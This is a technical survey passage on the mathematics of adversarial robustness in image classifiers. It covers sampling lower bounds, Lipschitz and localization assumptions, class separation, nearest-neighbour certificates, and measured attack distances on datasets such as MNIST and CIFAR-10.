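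The figure of 10¹⁶⁰ is so high largely because these functions can take very large values. With 45 units per layer and weights of up to 2, values can grow so much from layer to layer that the widest bump in the proof has a peak of about 10¹⁰. An error of 1/1024 is about one part in 10¹³ of that peak. The problem remains hard even if the error is measured relative to the peak. A bump's maximum height is proportional to its width, so a bump with M = 100 can be 1% as high as the widest one. A non-random method that guarantees an error below 1% of the highest peak must therefore place a sample in each of 50¹⁵ cells, or about 3 × 10²⁵.

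Tighter limits on the weights can make the theorem's bound uninformative. For q = 2, c = 2 and d = 3,072, the formula requires at least one sample for a network with 7 layers only if the error must be below about 0.00005. With 20 layers, that threshold rises to 0.44. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that, under strong limits on the weights, the exponential growth appears only at very small errors.

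A learner that chooses each sample point based on earlier answers can still miss a bump in the function. As long as every answer is zero, it samples the same points as it would for the zero function, so it cannot detect any bump that avoids those points.

Random sampling does not help either. Once its random choices are fixed, a randomized method is deterministic and misses at least half of the bumps on a sufficiently fine grid. It therefore still misses at least half of them on average over the random choices, so its expected error is large for at least one bump. The proof also allows the number of samples to vary from run to run, as long as the average is n. Measuring derivatives at the sample points does not help, because a bump is flat wherever it is zero.

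The matching upper bound comes from a very simple method. Place the samples on a regular grid with k points along each axis, and answer every input with the value at the centre of its grid cell. No input is farther than √d/(2k) from that centre, so the uniform error is at most K√d/(2k), where K is the Lipschitz constant of the true function. Using a bound on K for the whole class of networks, Berner and colleagues show that

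n ≤ C^d · η^(−d)

samples are enough, where C = √d · c^L if q ≤ 2, and C = d^(1−1/q) · c^L · B^((L−1)(1−2/q)) for networks of width B if q ≥ 2. The two bounds agree in how n depends on η, c and L, but differ by a factor that depends on d and q. The authors suspect that neither is the best possible.

These numbers reflect a limit of sampling, not of what networks can represent. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) shows that even for functions that small networks approximate very closely, a uniform guarantee from samples takes on the order of η^(−d) points, however fast the approximation improves as the networks grow. For functions that polynomials approximate well, by contrast, sampling can achieve the full approximation rate.

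### How far the answer at one sample reaches

A training point limits the true function's values nearby if the function cannot change too quickly. If the true function u has Lipschitz constant K, then |u(x′) − u(xᵢ)| ≤ K‖x′ − xᵢ‖ for every input x′, so at distance r from the training point xᵢ, the true value lies within K·r of the known value u(xᵢ). A single sample cannot give a better guarantee, because a function that rises with slope K in every direction from xᵢ and one that falls with the same slope can both match the sample.

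For a classification task, suppose the true function has Lipschitz constant K, equals +1 at training points of one class and −1 at those of the other, and gives the true label by its sign. The true label then cannot change within a distance of 1/K from any training point. Knowing K therefore gives a region around each training point where the true label is constant, which a certificate alone does not provide. If K is 2, this region has radius 0.5, regardless of the dimension or the number of training points.

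However, K has to come from outside the data, for example from the physics of the problem. Two training points with opposite labels at distance s show that K is at least 2/s, which may rule out a proposed value. But no finite set of points can confirm a value, because the true function may be steeper between them.

If we know only that the true function is a deep network, the guaranteed radius can become negligible. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, and a layer's weights stretch it by a factor of at most c if q ≤ 2, so the Lipschitz constant after L layers is at most c^L. For c = 2, the true value is sure to change by less than 1 within a radius of 1/128 with 7 layers, about one millionth with 20 and about 10⁻¹⁵ with 50.

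The bumps show that networks in the class can have the kind of steepness such a bound allows. For q = 2, a bump can have height c^L/(6Md). In 15 dimensions, a network with 20 layers and c = 2 can therefore be zero at a training point and exceed 1 at a distance of 0.0001. An error can thus lie arbitrarily close to a training point, although its size must shrink in proportion to the distance.

*Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces* (2023) gives a similar analysis of networks whose units square the ReLU output. For these networks, the bound on K grows doubly exponentially with depth, because the exponent of c is 2^L − 1 instead of L.

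If an attacker can alter the input, some error remains that more data cannot remove, even when K is known. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, compare the learner's answer at the altered input with the true value at the original one. The best answer is the midpoint between the highest and lowest true values among the possible originals. If the attacker can move the input by at most ε, the remaining error is at most K·ε. Peng and Yang prove that the best achievable uniform error is, up to a constant factor, the error without an attacker, which more samples reduce, plus the largest such remaining error in the class of target functions, which they do not.

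In high dimension, the ordinary error of estimating a function from samples usually exceeds the error an attack adds. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025), which studies average-type errors, shows that when the function has a known Lipschitz bound, an attack of size ε affects the rate of learning only if ε exceeds about n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of samples and d is the dimension. For 50 million samples in 3,072 dimensions, this threshold is 0.99. The formula ignores constants, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that any small perturbation adds little to the uncertainty that already exists between samples.

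Knowing K helps much more with the average error. *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a method for normally distributed inputs that needs (d + 1)^poly(K/η) samples, where poly stands for some polynomial. For a fixed ratio K/η, this grows only polynomially with d. The learned function also has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, so its error changes with a slope of at most 2K. An error of size e at one point therefore implies errors of at least e/2 throughout the ball of radius e/(4K) around it. In low dimension, a small average error would rule out such an error. In high dimension, the ball can have so little probability that its errors hardly affect the average.

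### Targets that are easier than the worst case

The theorem of Berner and colleagues is a worst-case result. Every learning method reconstructs some network in the class badly, but that network need not be the one that describes a given task. They do not settle whether the failure is typical.

Their experiments offer some evidence that spikes arise without anyone deliberately adding them. They generated 40 networks with random weights and trained other networks to imitate them, in one and three dimensions and with 100 to 100,000 samples. The largest errors were clearly greater than the average errors. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the average was 0.00024, because the random network had spikes between the samples. The experiments do not show how common such spikes are in image classifiers, which have far more input dimensions.

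The theorem also concerns real-valued functions, while a classifier only has to get the label right. An error of 0.19 in a score doesn't change the label if the margin is large enough. But *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) shows that classifiers face a limit too. Under the error-set definition, and without assumptions about the input distribution, no non-trivial class of labelling rules is robustly learnable from a polynomial number of random examples, even with unlimited computing power.

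Extra labels near the training points may not be enough to bound the error between them. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers rules that require certain bits of a binary string to have particular values. When the strings are uniformly distributed, requesting labels for individual nearby strings does not increase the number of bit changes that a learner can withstand.

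*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies a much stronger source of information. The learner can check whether its rule is right throughout a region around a training point, and it receives a counterexample if the rule is wrong. Robust learning without assumptions about the distribution remains impossible for many classes of rules if this region is smaller than the attacker's, but becomes possible when the two regions have the same radius.

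The theorem does not apply when the learner can exclude most networks in advance. Berner and colleagues give polynomials as an example. In one variable, n values determine a polynomial of degree below n exactly, including its values between the samples. Similar results hold for polynomials with many variables but few terms. If the learner knows that a polynomial approximates the target well, it can fit the polynomial first and then write it as a network. This would fix most of the network's weights in advance, which is very different from ordinary training.

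Assuming smoothness alone is not enough to bound the error between training samples. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral, 2010) cites a theorem about functions of d variables whose derivatives of every order are at most 1 in size. With fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ samples, no method can guarantee a uniform error below 1, and always answering zero already guarantees an error of at most 1. In 3,072 dimensions, this threshold is about 10⁴⁶² samples.

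Fornasier and colleagues give a method for learning functions that depend on the input only through a few weighted sums of its coordinates. It estimates the weights from small differences between function values, and the number of values it needs grows polynomially with d. But samples can miss even a function of one weighted sum if it is zero everywhere on a sphere except in a small cap, and there are exponentially many directions in which such caps do not overlap. To exclude this case, Fornasier and colleagues assume that a few coordinates carry most of the weight and that the function varies enough on average. Their method must also be able to evaluate the function at any point, which a fixed collection of labelled photographs does not allow.

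### Functions that are smooth on average

A single steep place makes a function's Lipschitz constant large, even if the function is almost flat everywhere else. Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, replace the constant with an average. They define the local slope of a function u at x as the largest value of |u(x) − u(x′)|/‖x − x′‖ over all other inputs x′. The Lipschitz constant K is the largest local slope, and the average slope, written K̄ here, is the mean local slope at a random input. K̄ can be small even if u is very steep in places that random inputs rarely reach.

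With this assumption, learning bounds depend on K̄ instead of K, which can improve them greatly. Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski (2023), in *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness*, show that about K̄^d/η^(d+1) samples are enough for an average error of η, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on d, and prove that this is nearly optimal. The number of samples is still exponential in d, but steepness in rare places no longer increases it.

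Because the average local slope is K̄, Markov's inequality implies that at most 1% of inputs have a local slope of 100K̄ or more. Around each of the other 99%, the true value changes by less than 100K̄·r within distance r. A typical training point therefore has a local guarantee, but the learner cannot tell from the labels which points are exceptions.

A small average slope also does not rule out the bumps that prevent a uniform guarantee. For example, a bump of height 1 and half-width 0.01 at the centre of the 15-dimensional unit cube has a Lipschitz constant K of about 390. If inputs are spread evenly over the cube, the average slope is only about 0.9, because most inputs are more than 1 away from the peak. Making the bump ten times narrower raises K to about 3,900 and leaves the average almost unchanged.

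The assumption that the average slope is small is also harder to check than an ordinary Lipschitz bound. Knowing the whole function is enough to verify its Lipschitz constant, but its average slope also depends on the distribution of inputs. Ashlagi and colleagues point out that a learner who sees only samples from that distribution can become increasingly confident that the average slope is small, but never certain.

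## Whether real images meet the assumptions of the impossibility results

The theorems about nearby errors all depend on assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. The cube theorem requires each class to have a probability density with a modest upper limit. The general theorem about error sets requires a concentrated space, and a third result requires images generated by a smooth function from simple random numbers. Real images may satisfy none of these assumptions. Measurements suggest that they violate the density assumption so strongly that the cube theorem guarantees nothing about small changes to them. The networks trained on the same images were still easy to fool.

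### Images from a smooth generator

An image generator is a function g that turns a list z of m independent draws from the standard normal distribution into an image. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from such a function and that it is smooth, so that a small change to z makes only a small change to the image. In the simplest case, g has a Lipschitz constant K.

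Suppose no class makes up more than half of the images. For any classifier whatsoever, the share of images with a change of answer within distance ε is then at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ε²/(2K²)).

The proof maps each class back to the random lists that generate its images, then applies the same expansion result for the normal distribution that is used to prove the cube theorem. Most lists therefore lie within a short distance t of a list whose image gets a different label. Because g is smooth, the two images differ by at most K·t.

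At ε = 2K the bound is 83%. To judge whether 2K is small, Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length equals that of the random lists, about √m. If K = 1 and m = 10,000, a change of length 2 is enough to alter the predicted class of most images, which have a length of about 100. A sharper form of the theorem, which takes class sizes into account, gives 95% at ε = 2K for two equally common classes and more than 99% for ten.

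All these changes produce another image that g can generate. An attacker who can also leave that set may succeed with a smaller change, but a suitable classifier ensures that it is smaller by at most a factor of two. Such a classifier can be built from one that resists changes up to r within the set, by first replacing each input with the nearest generated image. If an attacker moves a generated image x by less than r/2, the nearest generated image is also less than r/2 from the altered input. That image is therefore less than r from x, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

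Fawzi and colleagues evaluated their bounds on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and consider the bounds informative baselines for the greatest robustness any classifier could reach. The bounds apply to photographs only if a smooth generator with many random inputs can describe such images. In that case, small changes must also fool people on any classification task with these images. The researchers leave open whether this is true or whether people are robust, which would mean that no such generator describes natural images.

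There is some reason to doubt that real images meet the assumption. A generator with a Lipschitz constant maps a connected space to a connected set, so it has to produce images that pass gradually from one class to the next. If real classes have gaps between them, a generator can reproduce those gaps only by having a jump. The theorem allows jumps, but it guarantees nothing for ε up to the size of the jump.

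### Robustness requires a localized class

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what the data must look like if a robust classifier exists. Their inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. A class is localized if a set of volume at most C · exp(−dε), for some constant C, holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability. If a classifier's robust error, the share of inputs it gets wrong after the worst change of length ε, is at most δ, then at least one class is localized with the same ε and δ. If all classes are also equally common, every class is localized, with δ multiplied by the number of classes.

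The proof shrinks a region. Let A be the region where the classifier gives a certain label, and let A⁻ be the part of A whose points have their whole ε-ball inside A. An input of that class is safe only if it lies in A⁻, so for at least one class A⁻ must hold 1 − δ of the probability. Expanding A⁻ by ε gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which limits how little volume an expansion can add, then gives

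Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − ε)^d · Vol(A) ≤ exp(−dε) · Vol(A).

In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Removing an outer layer 1% as thick as the radius leaves 97% of the volume in three dimensions, but only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it in 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10 images. A ball of radius 29 contains the whole cube of possible images and every point within 0.5 of it. So if a classifier resists ℓ2 changes of 0.5, nearly all of some class must lie in less than 10⁻²³ of the volume the classifier assigns to that class.

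This condition is weaker than it looks, so finding that a dataset is localized is little evidence of whether a robust classifier exists for it. The theorem assumes that every input lies at least ε inside the unit ball, so that no attack leaves the ball. Any such distribution fits into a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)^d of the full volume, so it is already localized regardless of the classifier. The theorem adds only that the constant C can be the volume of one decision region instead of the whole ball.

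Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, prove a similar theorem for an attacker who may change a limited number of values by any amount. The theorem doesn't need the assumption about the edge, and its volume bound is C · exp(−ε²/d), where ε is the number of changed values and C is at least 1. They argue that people can still classify images correctly after a few pixels change, so ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, must be localized, though to an unknown degree. But for images with d = 3,072 values, resistance to 10 changes gives an exponential factor of 0.97, which barely tightens the bound. Even a factor of one in a million requires resistance to about 200 changes.

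The 2024 paper replaced the earlier word "concentrated" with "localized" because the two properties are different, and a distribution can have both. In the earlier example, the class that fills a cube with sides of one half is localized, but sets inside that cube still expand as they do in the unit cube, with every distance halved. If a classifier errs on part of a localized class, its errors can therefore lie even closer to typical members of that class.

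### Localized classes with a gap between them

Localization alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes may occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class must have a set that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ then exists. It assigns each class's label throughout the ε-expansion of that class's set, except where expansions overlap.

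For example, suppose two classes evenly fill two balls of radius 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, with their centres a distance of 1 apart. The rule that picks the nearer centre has its boundary halfway between the balls, 0.4 from each, so no change shorter than 0.4 to a point in either ball can alter its classification. The density inside the balls is so high that the cube theorem gives no useful bound. Concentration of measure still applies within each ball. If a classifier errs on 1% of one ball, the mean distance from the ball's points to the nearest error is at most about 0.004. The nearest-centre rule is exempt from this bound only because it makes no errors in either ball.

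A robust classifier can exist even when only one class is localized. In an example by Pal and colleagues, the inputs lie on a unit sphere, one class stays within 0.1 of a pole, and the other spreads evenly over the rest. They draw the boundary at the edge of the localized class, so every member of that class is within 0.1 of it. A boundary 0.8 from the pole works much better because of concentration of measure. In 500 dimensions, almost all of the spread-out class lies near the equator, about 1.57 from the pole, so the robust error stays below one in 10,000 even for changes of length 0.6.

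A gap of ε instead of 2ε is not enough in general, though Pal and colleagues suspect it might be. If each class is a single point and the points are 1.5ε apart, an attacker can move either one to the midpoint, where the classifier can assign only one label.

They expect photographs to have such gaps, because a small change to a picture of a dog is unlikely to produce a picture of a cat. Measuring how densely a class is packed does not test this claim, which is about the true labelling.

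### Certificates built from training points

For one kind of localized data, Pal and colleagues built a classifier whose certificates come directly from the training points. They assume that each class lies close to its own low-dimensional linear subspace, which is a flat surface through the origin, like a plane in ordinary space. The classifier tries to rebuild an input from a few training points, and the labels of the points it uses determine the answer. In geometric terms, it works as follows:

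1. The training points s₁, …, sₙ define a many-sided body, consisting of all points v for which the product sᵢ·v lies between −1 and 1 for every i. Each training point thus contributes two opposite sides.
2. The classifier multiplies the input x by a fixed number τ and finds the point of the body nearest to τx.
3. It looks up which sides that nearest point lies on and returns the most common label among the training points that contributed them.

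The certificate is the set of all inputs whose nearest points lie on the same face of the body. These inputs use the same training points, so they get the same answer.

Suppose the training points are (1, 0) with label A and (0, 1) with label B, so the body is the square with corners at (±1, ±1). With τ = 2, the input (1.5, 0.25) becomes (3, 0.5), and the nearest point of the square is (1, 0.5). This lies on the side that belongs to the training point (1, 0), so the answer is A. The same is true for every input whose first coordinate is at least 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5. This strip extends infinitely to the right, so the certificate for (1.5, 0.25) includes rightward changes of any length, but an upward change of 0.25 reaches the strip's edge.

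Pal and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 10,000 training images scaled to length 1. The method labelled about 97% of the test digits correctly. They compared it with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The share of digits that smoothing certified with the correct label fell below 10%, the level of guessing, at a radius of about 0.06. Attacks at a distance of about 0.4, inside the new method's certified regions, also pushed the smoothed classifier's accuracy below 10%, but provably could not change the new classifier's answers.

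The comparison favours the new method, because the attacks stay inside the regions it certifies. Those regions can be thin in some directions, and finding the largest ball that fits inside one is too slow in high dimension. The construction requires clean training points that lie exactly on the subspaces, and the authors acknowledge that real data may not have this structure. For CIFAR-10 they used features computed by another network instead of pixels, and left open whether a small change to the pixels could make a large change to those features.

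### How concentrated MNIST and CIFAR-10 are

The general theorem about error sets makes no assumption about density, so localization does not refute it. It does require large sets to expand quickly. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) develops a way to estimate from samples whether they do. Among sets with at least a given probability, such as 5%, the method looks for the one whose ε-expansion has the least probability. If that expansion has a probability of 30%, then every classifier with a 5% error rate has an error within ε of at least 30% of inputs.

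No one can search through all sets, and the true distribution can't be known from a finite sample, so the researchers searched only among simple sets. These are unions of balls for ℓ2 changes and the regions outside unions of boxes for ℓ∞ changes. The estimate converges to the true value if the number of balls or boxes, k, grows and the number of samples grows at least as fast as k⁴. In practice, for ℓ∞ changes, the search encloses dense clusters of images in boxes and treats everything outside as the error set.

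The table compares the best sets they found with robustly trained networks of the time. The last column gives the share of test images within ε of an error for the constructed sets, and the share on which attacks succeeded for the networks.

| Images and largest change | Classifier | Error rate | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | constructed error set | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| | trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
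| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | constructed error set | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| | trained network | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | constructed error set | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| | trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On MNIST with ℓ∞ changes, the network's robustness is close to that of the constructed set. In the other settings, the network is much less robust, so concentration alone cannot explain its fragility.

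These images are also far less concentrated than a uniform cube. On CIFAR-10, the researchers found a set containing 5.14% of the images that grew to only 5.83% when expanded by an ℓ2 distance of 0.49. In a uniform cube, the same expansion would grow any set of that size to at least 34%. Gilmer and colleagues had earlier found a set containing 1% of the MNIST images that was on average 6.59 away from the rest. In a uniform cube of any dimension, that mean distance cannot exceed about 0.93.

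The search covers only some sets, so it may have missed one that grows more slowly, and the true limit on robustness may be even weaker. Sampling error, however, can make the limit look weaker than it is. For changes of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the expanded set covered 20% of the training images but 29% of the test images, so the search had partly adapted to its sample. Mahloujifar and colleagues also point out that their calculation assumes a classifier that is correct everywhere outside the error set, and that learning such a classifier might be infeasible.

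### How much volume an image class fills

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested localization directly on photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30) and AI-generated pictures labelled by the program that made them (ResynthDB). They reduced the same images to several resolutions, which changed their dimension but not their content. For each class, they drew a box around all its images and wrote the box's volume as exp(−λd). A larger λ means stronger localization. If the cube of all possible images has sides of length 1, the typical side of the box has length exp(−λ).

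| Average λ per class | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the typical side shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05. A class that fits into such a box must have a density of at least exp(λd) somewhere, so the cube theorem guarantees nothing until the mean squared change per value exceeds roughly λ/π. At λ = 0.80 this is about 0.25, equivalent to changing every value by half its range. In the same study, untargeted attacks, which can cause any wrong label, succeeded on 90% of the images with mean squared changes below 0.001.

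The measured values of λ should be read with caution. A box around n images is flat in some directions unless n exceeds the dimension, which is 27,648 for 96 by 96 images. VegSeed has only 300 images per class, so the researchers made 100 altered versions of each by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. This gave 30,000 images per class, slightly more than the dimension. The lengths of many of the box's sides therefore reflect these alterations rather than the variety of real seeds. The researchers describe the augmentation as a numerical device and do not claim that it represents the true class.

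The small surplus of images over dimensions also affects the trend, because it makes the sample much thinner in some directions than the distribution it comes from. For independent, normally distributed samples, this effect alone would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 by 96, but less than 0.03 at 32 by 32. It could explain part of the rise from 0.80 to 2.91, but hardly all of it. Using the box also introduces an error in the opposite direction, because a class may not fill the whole box around it.

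The conclusion about the cube theorem holds despite all these doubts, because it requires only a tiny λ. In 3,072 dimensions, with a mean squared change of 10⁻⁴, the guarantee already disappears if a class fills a cube with sides of 0.999 instead of 1.

The measurements provide much less evidence about whether classes are distinct. A box around the whole VegSeed collection has λ = 2.31 at 96 by 96, against an average of 2.91 for single classes. Most of the localization is thus common to all the images, probably because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test whether the classes are also well separated, and they consider such a test generally intractable for real image distributions.

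### Attacks at higher resolution

Since the theory no longer settled the matter, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 trained networks. These covered every combination of four architectures, four defence settings (no defence or one of three defences), four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400, and the three datasets. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this figure fell from the lowest resolution to the highest by a factor of about 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB.

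Because ε² is d times the mean squared change per value, the change per value can fall as d grows without the errors moving closer in ℓ2 distance. The next table converts the results for one undefended VegSeed network based on the image encoder CLIP.

| Resolution | d | Mean squared change | ℓ2 distance ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.15 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 9.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.21 |
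| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 3.66 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.27 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.29 |

At the higher resolution, the attack changes each value a tenth as much, but the total distance nearly doubles, so a certificate with a fixed ℓ2 radius would be easier to satisfy. For the undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, however, the total distance falls from 0.29 to 0.16.

The CLIP results also do not isolate the effect of dimension. CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224, so the network always receives 150,528 values. The trend in its results must come from something else, such as the resizing or the finer detail in the larger pictures. More generally, an attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks causes the overall pattern.

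The cube theorem does not apply to these images, so it does not prove that every classifier of them must be fragile. Even so, at 400 by 400 pixels, the most robust networks for the seed and food photographs misclassified 90% of the images they had originally classified correctly, after changes of typically less than two storage steps per value.

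## Whether the true label stays constant near a training point

A certificate at a training point proves that the classifier is correct throughout a ball only if the true label is constant on that ball. One reason to assume this is separation, the smallest distance between two inputs with different true labels. If every photograph of a cat is at least s away from every photograph of a dog, no change smaller than s can turn a photograph of one animal into a photograph of the other. A single classifier can then also give the correct label around every photograph, but only up to a distance of s/2.

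### Separated classes allow a robust classifier

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, construct such a classifier for any two classes whose inputs are at least 2r apart. Let D₊(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input of the positive class and D₋(x) the distance to the nearest input of the negative class. The score is half the difference of the two distances, divided by r:

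F(x) = (D₋(x) − D₊(x)) / (2r)

The classifier answers "positive" where F is above zero and "negative" where it is below.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. If x moves by a distance δ, its distance to any fixed point changes by at most δ, so D₊ and D₋ also change by at most δ each. Their difference changes by at most 2δ and F by at most δ/r, so F has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. At an input of the positive class, D₊ is zero and D₋ is at least 2r, so F is at least 1. A move shorter than r lowers F by less than 1 and leaves it positive. The same argument holds for the negative class with the signs reversed.

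With more than two classes, the score of each class is the distance from x to the nearest input of that class, divided by r, and the classifier predicts the class with the lowest score. At an input of class y, the score of y is 0 and all other scores are at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so y still has the lowest score.

If two inputs with different labels are exactly 2r apart, the radius cannot be larger than r, because both balls would then contain the midpoint. The score's Lipschitz constant also cannot be smaller than 1/r if the score is +1 at one input and −1 at the other. Assuming a separation therefore serves the same purpose as assuming a value of K in the K·r bound for training samples, and both assumptions have to come from outside the data.

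On separated data, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. Some researchers had argued that robustness must reduce accuracy, using an artificial distribution in which one feature almost always matches the label and many weaker features follow normal distributions. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this example are not separated, because the tails of the normal distributions overlap, and that the argument applies only to changes of at least 2r.

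The best boundary depends on how distance is measured. For the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions described earlier, the best boundary against ℓ2 changes is the sphere halfway between them, 0.15 from each. According to the formula in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, the best boundary against ℓ∞ changes comes within 0.033 of the inner sphere in ℓ2 distance. A classifier with the largest possible safety margin under one distance can therefore have a small margin under the other.

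### A certificate from the nearest training points

Computing F for real photographs would require every photograph in each class. If we use only the training points instead, we get the nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the label of the closest training point. It has a simple certificate. Suppose the nearest training point of the predicted class is at distance a from the input x, and the nearest training point of any other class is at distance b. After a move of length δ, the predicted class is at most a + δ away and every other class is at least b − δ away. The answer cannot change while a + δ is less than b − δ, so it is constant within

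(b − a)/2.

If a = 0.30 and b = 0.42, the certified radius is 0.06. After a move of 0.05, the predicted class is at most 0.35 away and the others are at least 0.37 away.

The certificate holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but it can be loose. In ℓ2, suppose there is one training point of each class, the two points are 5 apart, and x is at distance a = 3 from one and b = 4 from the other. The boundary is the flat surface halfway between the points, at distance (b² − a²)/(2 × 5) = 0.7 from x, while the certificate gives 0.5. The two values are equal only if x lies on the line segment between the points.

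At a training point, a is zero and the certified radius is b/2. So if no two training points with different labels coincide, stability can be certified near every training point, in any dimension and without analysing a network. The certificate does not show that the certified answer is right, because its derivation does not use the true labelling.

### Gaps between image classes

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label. They did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The table lists the smallest distances next to the radii they used in robustness tests.

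| Images | Test radius | Smallest gap within the training set | Half of that gap | Smallest gap from a test image to the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

Half the gap exceeds the test radius in every row, although for SVHN only by a factor of 1.5.

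These figures leave out a few images. One SVHN picture appears twice in the training set, once with the label 1 and once with the label 5, so the gap in the complete set is zero. The researchers removed both copies and a very noisy picture with a clearly wrong label, three of the 73,257 examples in total. In Restricted ImageNet they removed three pairs of identical pictures, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy pictures. Removing a wrong label is reasonable, but the theorem then applies only to the cleaned data. Contradictory training labels also show that the condition f(xᵢ) = yᵢ can hold for a wrong yᵢ.

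The nearest-neighbour certificate gives every CIFAR-10 training image a radius of at least 0.106, or 27 storage steps. Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements with randomly assigned labels, and the smallest gap between differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 was still 0.125. The certificate would therefore give every training image a radius of at least 0.06, twice the usual test radius, even though its label was chosen at random.

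Yang and colleagues trained some ordinary networks on the test images as well, to check that such networks can represent a robust classifier. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, these networks stayed correct on at least 99.9% of the images under attack. Because training included the test labels, this result shows only that such networks exist for these particular images.

### From a gap in the sample to the true separation

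The smallest distance in a sample is never less than the smallest distance in the whole population. An observed gap is therefore only an upper bound on the true separation, but the theorem requires a lower bound.

In high dimensions, a sample can suggest a large gap between classes that actually touch. Suppose we draw 50,000 points uniformly at random from the unit cube in 3,072 dimensions and label each by whether its first coordinate exceeds ½. The true separation between the classes is zero. But two random points are within ℓ∞ distance t of each other with probability (1 − (1 − t)²)³⁰⁷², so even among the roughly 600 million pairs with different labels, the closest will typically be about 0.92 apart. A billion points would reduce this only to about 0.89.

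Something similar seems to happen with photographs. In CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with another label is 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. Most of this distance exists because any two photographs differ greatly somewhere, whatever their classes. The labels matter more for the closest pairs, where the smallest gap is 0.212 with the real labels and 0.125 with random ones.

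Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not prove perfect robustness on the whole distribution, but they argue that close pairs with different labels must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. This weaker claim has good support from CIFAR-10, where none of the 10,000 test images lies within 0.062, twice the test radius, of a training image with another label. If new images come from the same source, with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 10,000 will lie that close to a training image with another label. But a certificate covers the whole ball around a training point, and most of that ball is filled with altered images that the source may never produce.

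### Changes that give a digit a new label

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that alter what people see in it but not the classifier's prediction. They call the resulting images invariance-based adversarial examples. In the terms of the background section, such an image enters the error set because its true label changes while the prediction stays the same.

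The researchers started with 100 random MNIST test digits. For each one, a program slightly rotated, shifted or resized training digits of other classes and looked for a similar one. It then moved every pixel of the original towards that digit by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them gave the digit the same new label.

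| Change | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| a few pixels by any amount, by program | 55% |

In the last row, the successful changes altered a median of 25 of the 784 pixels.

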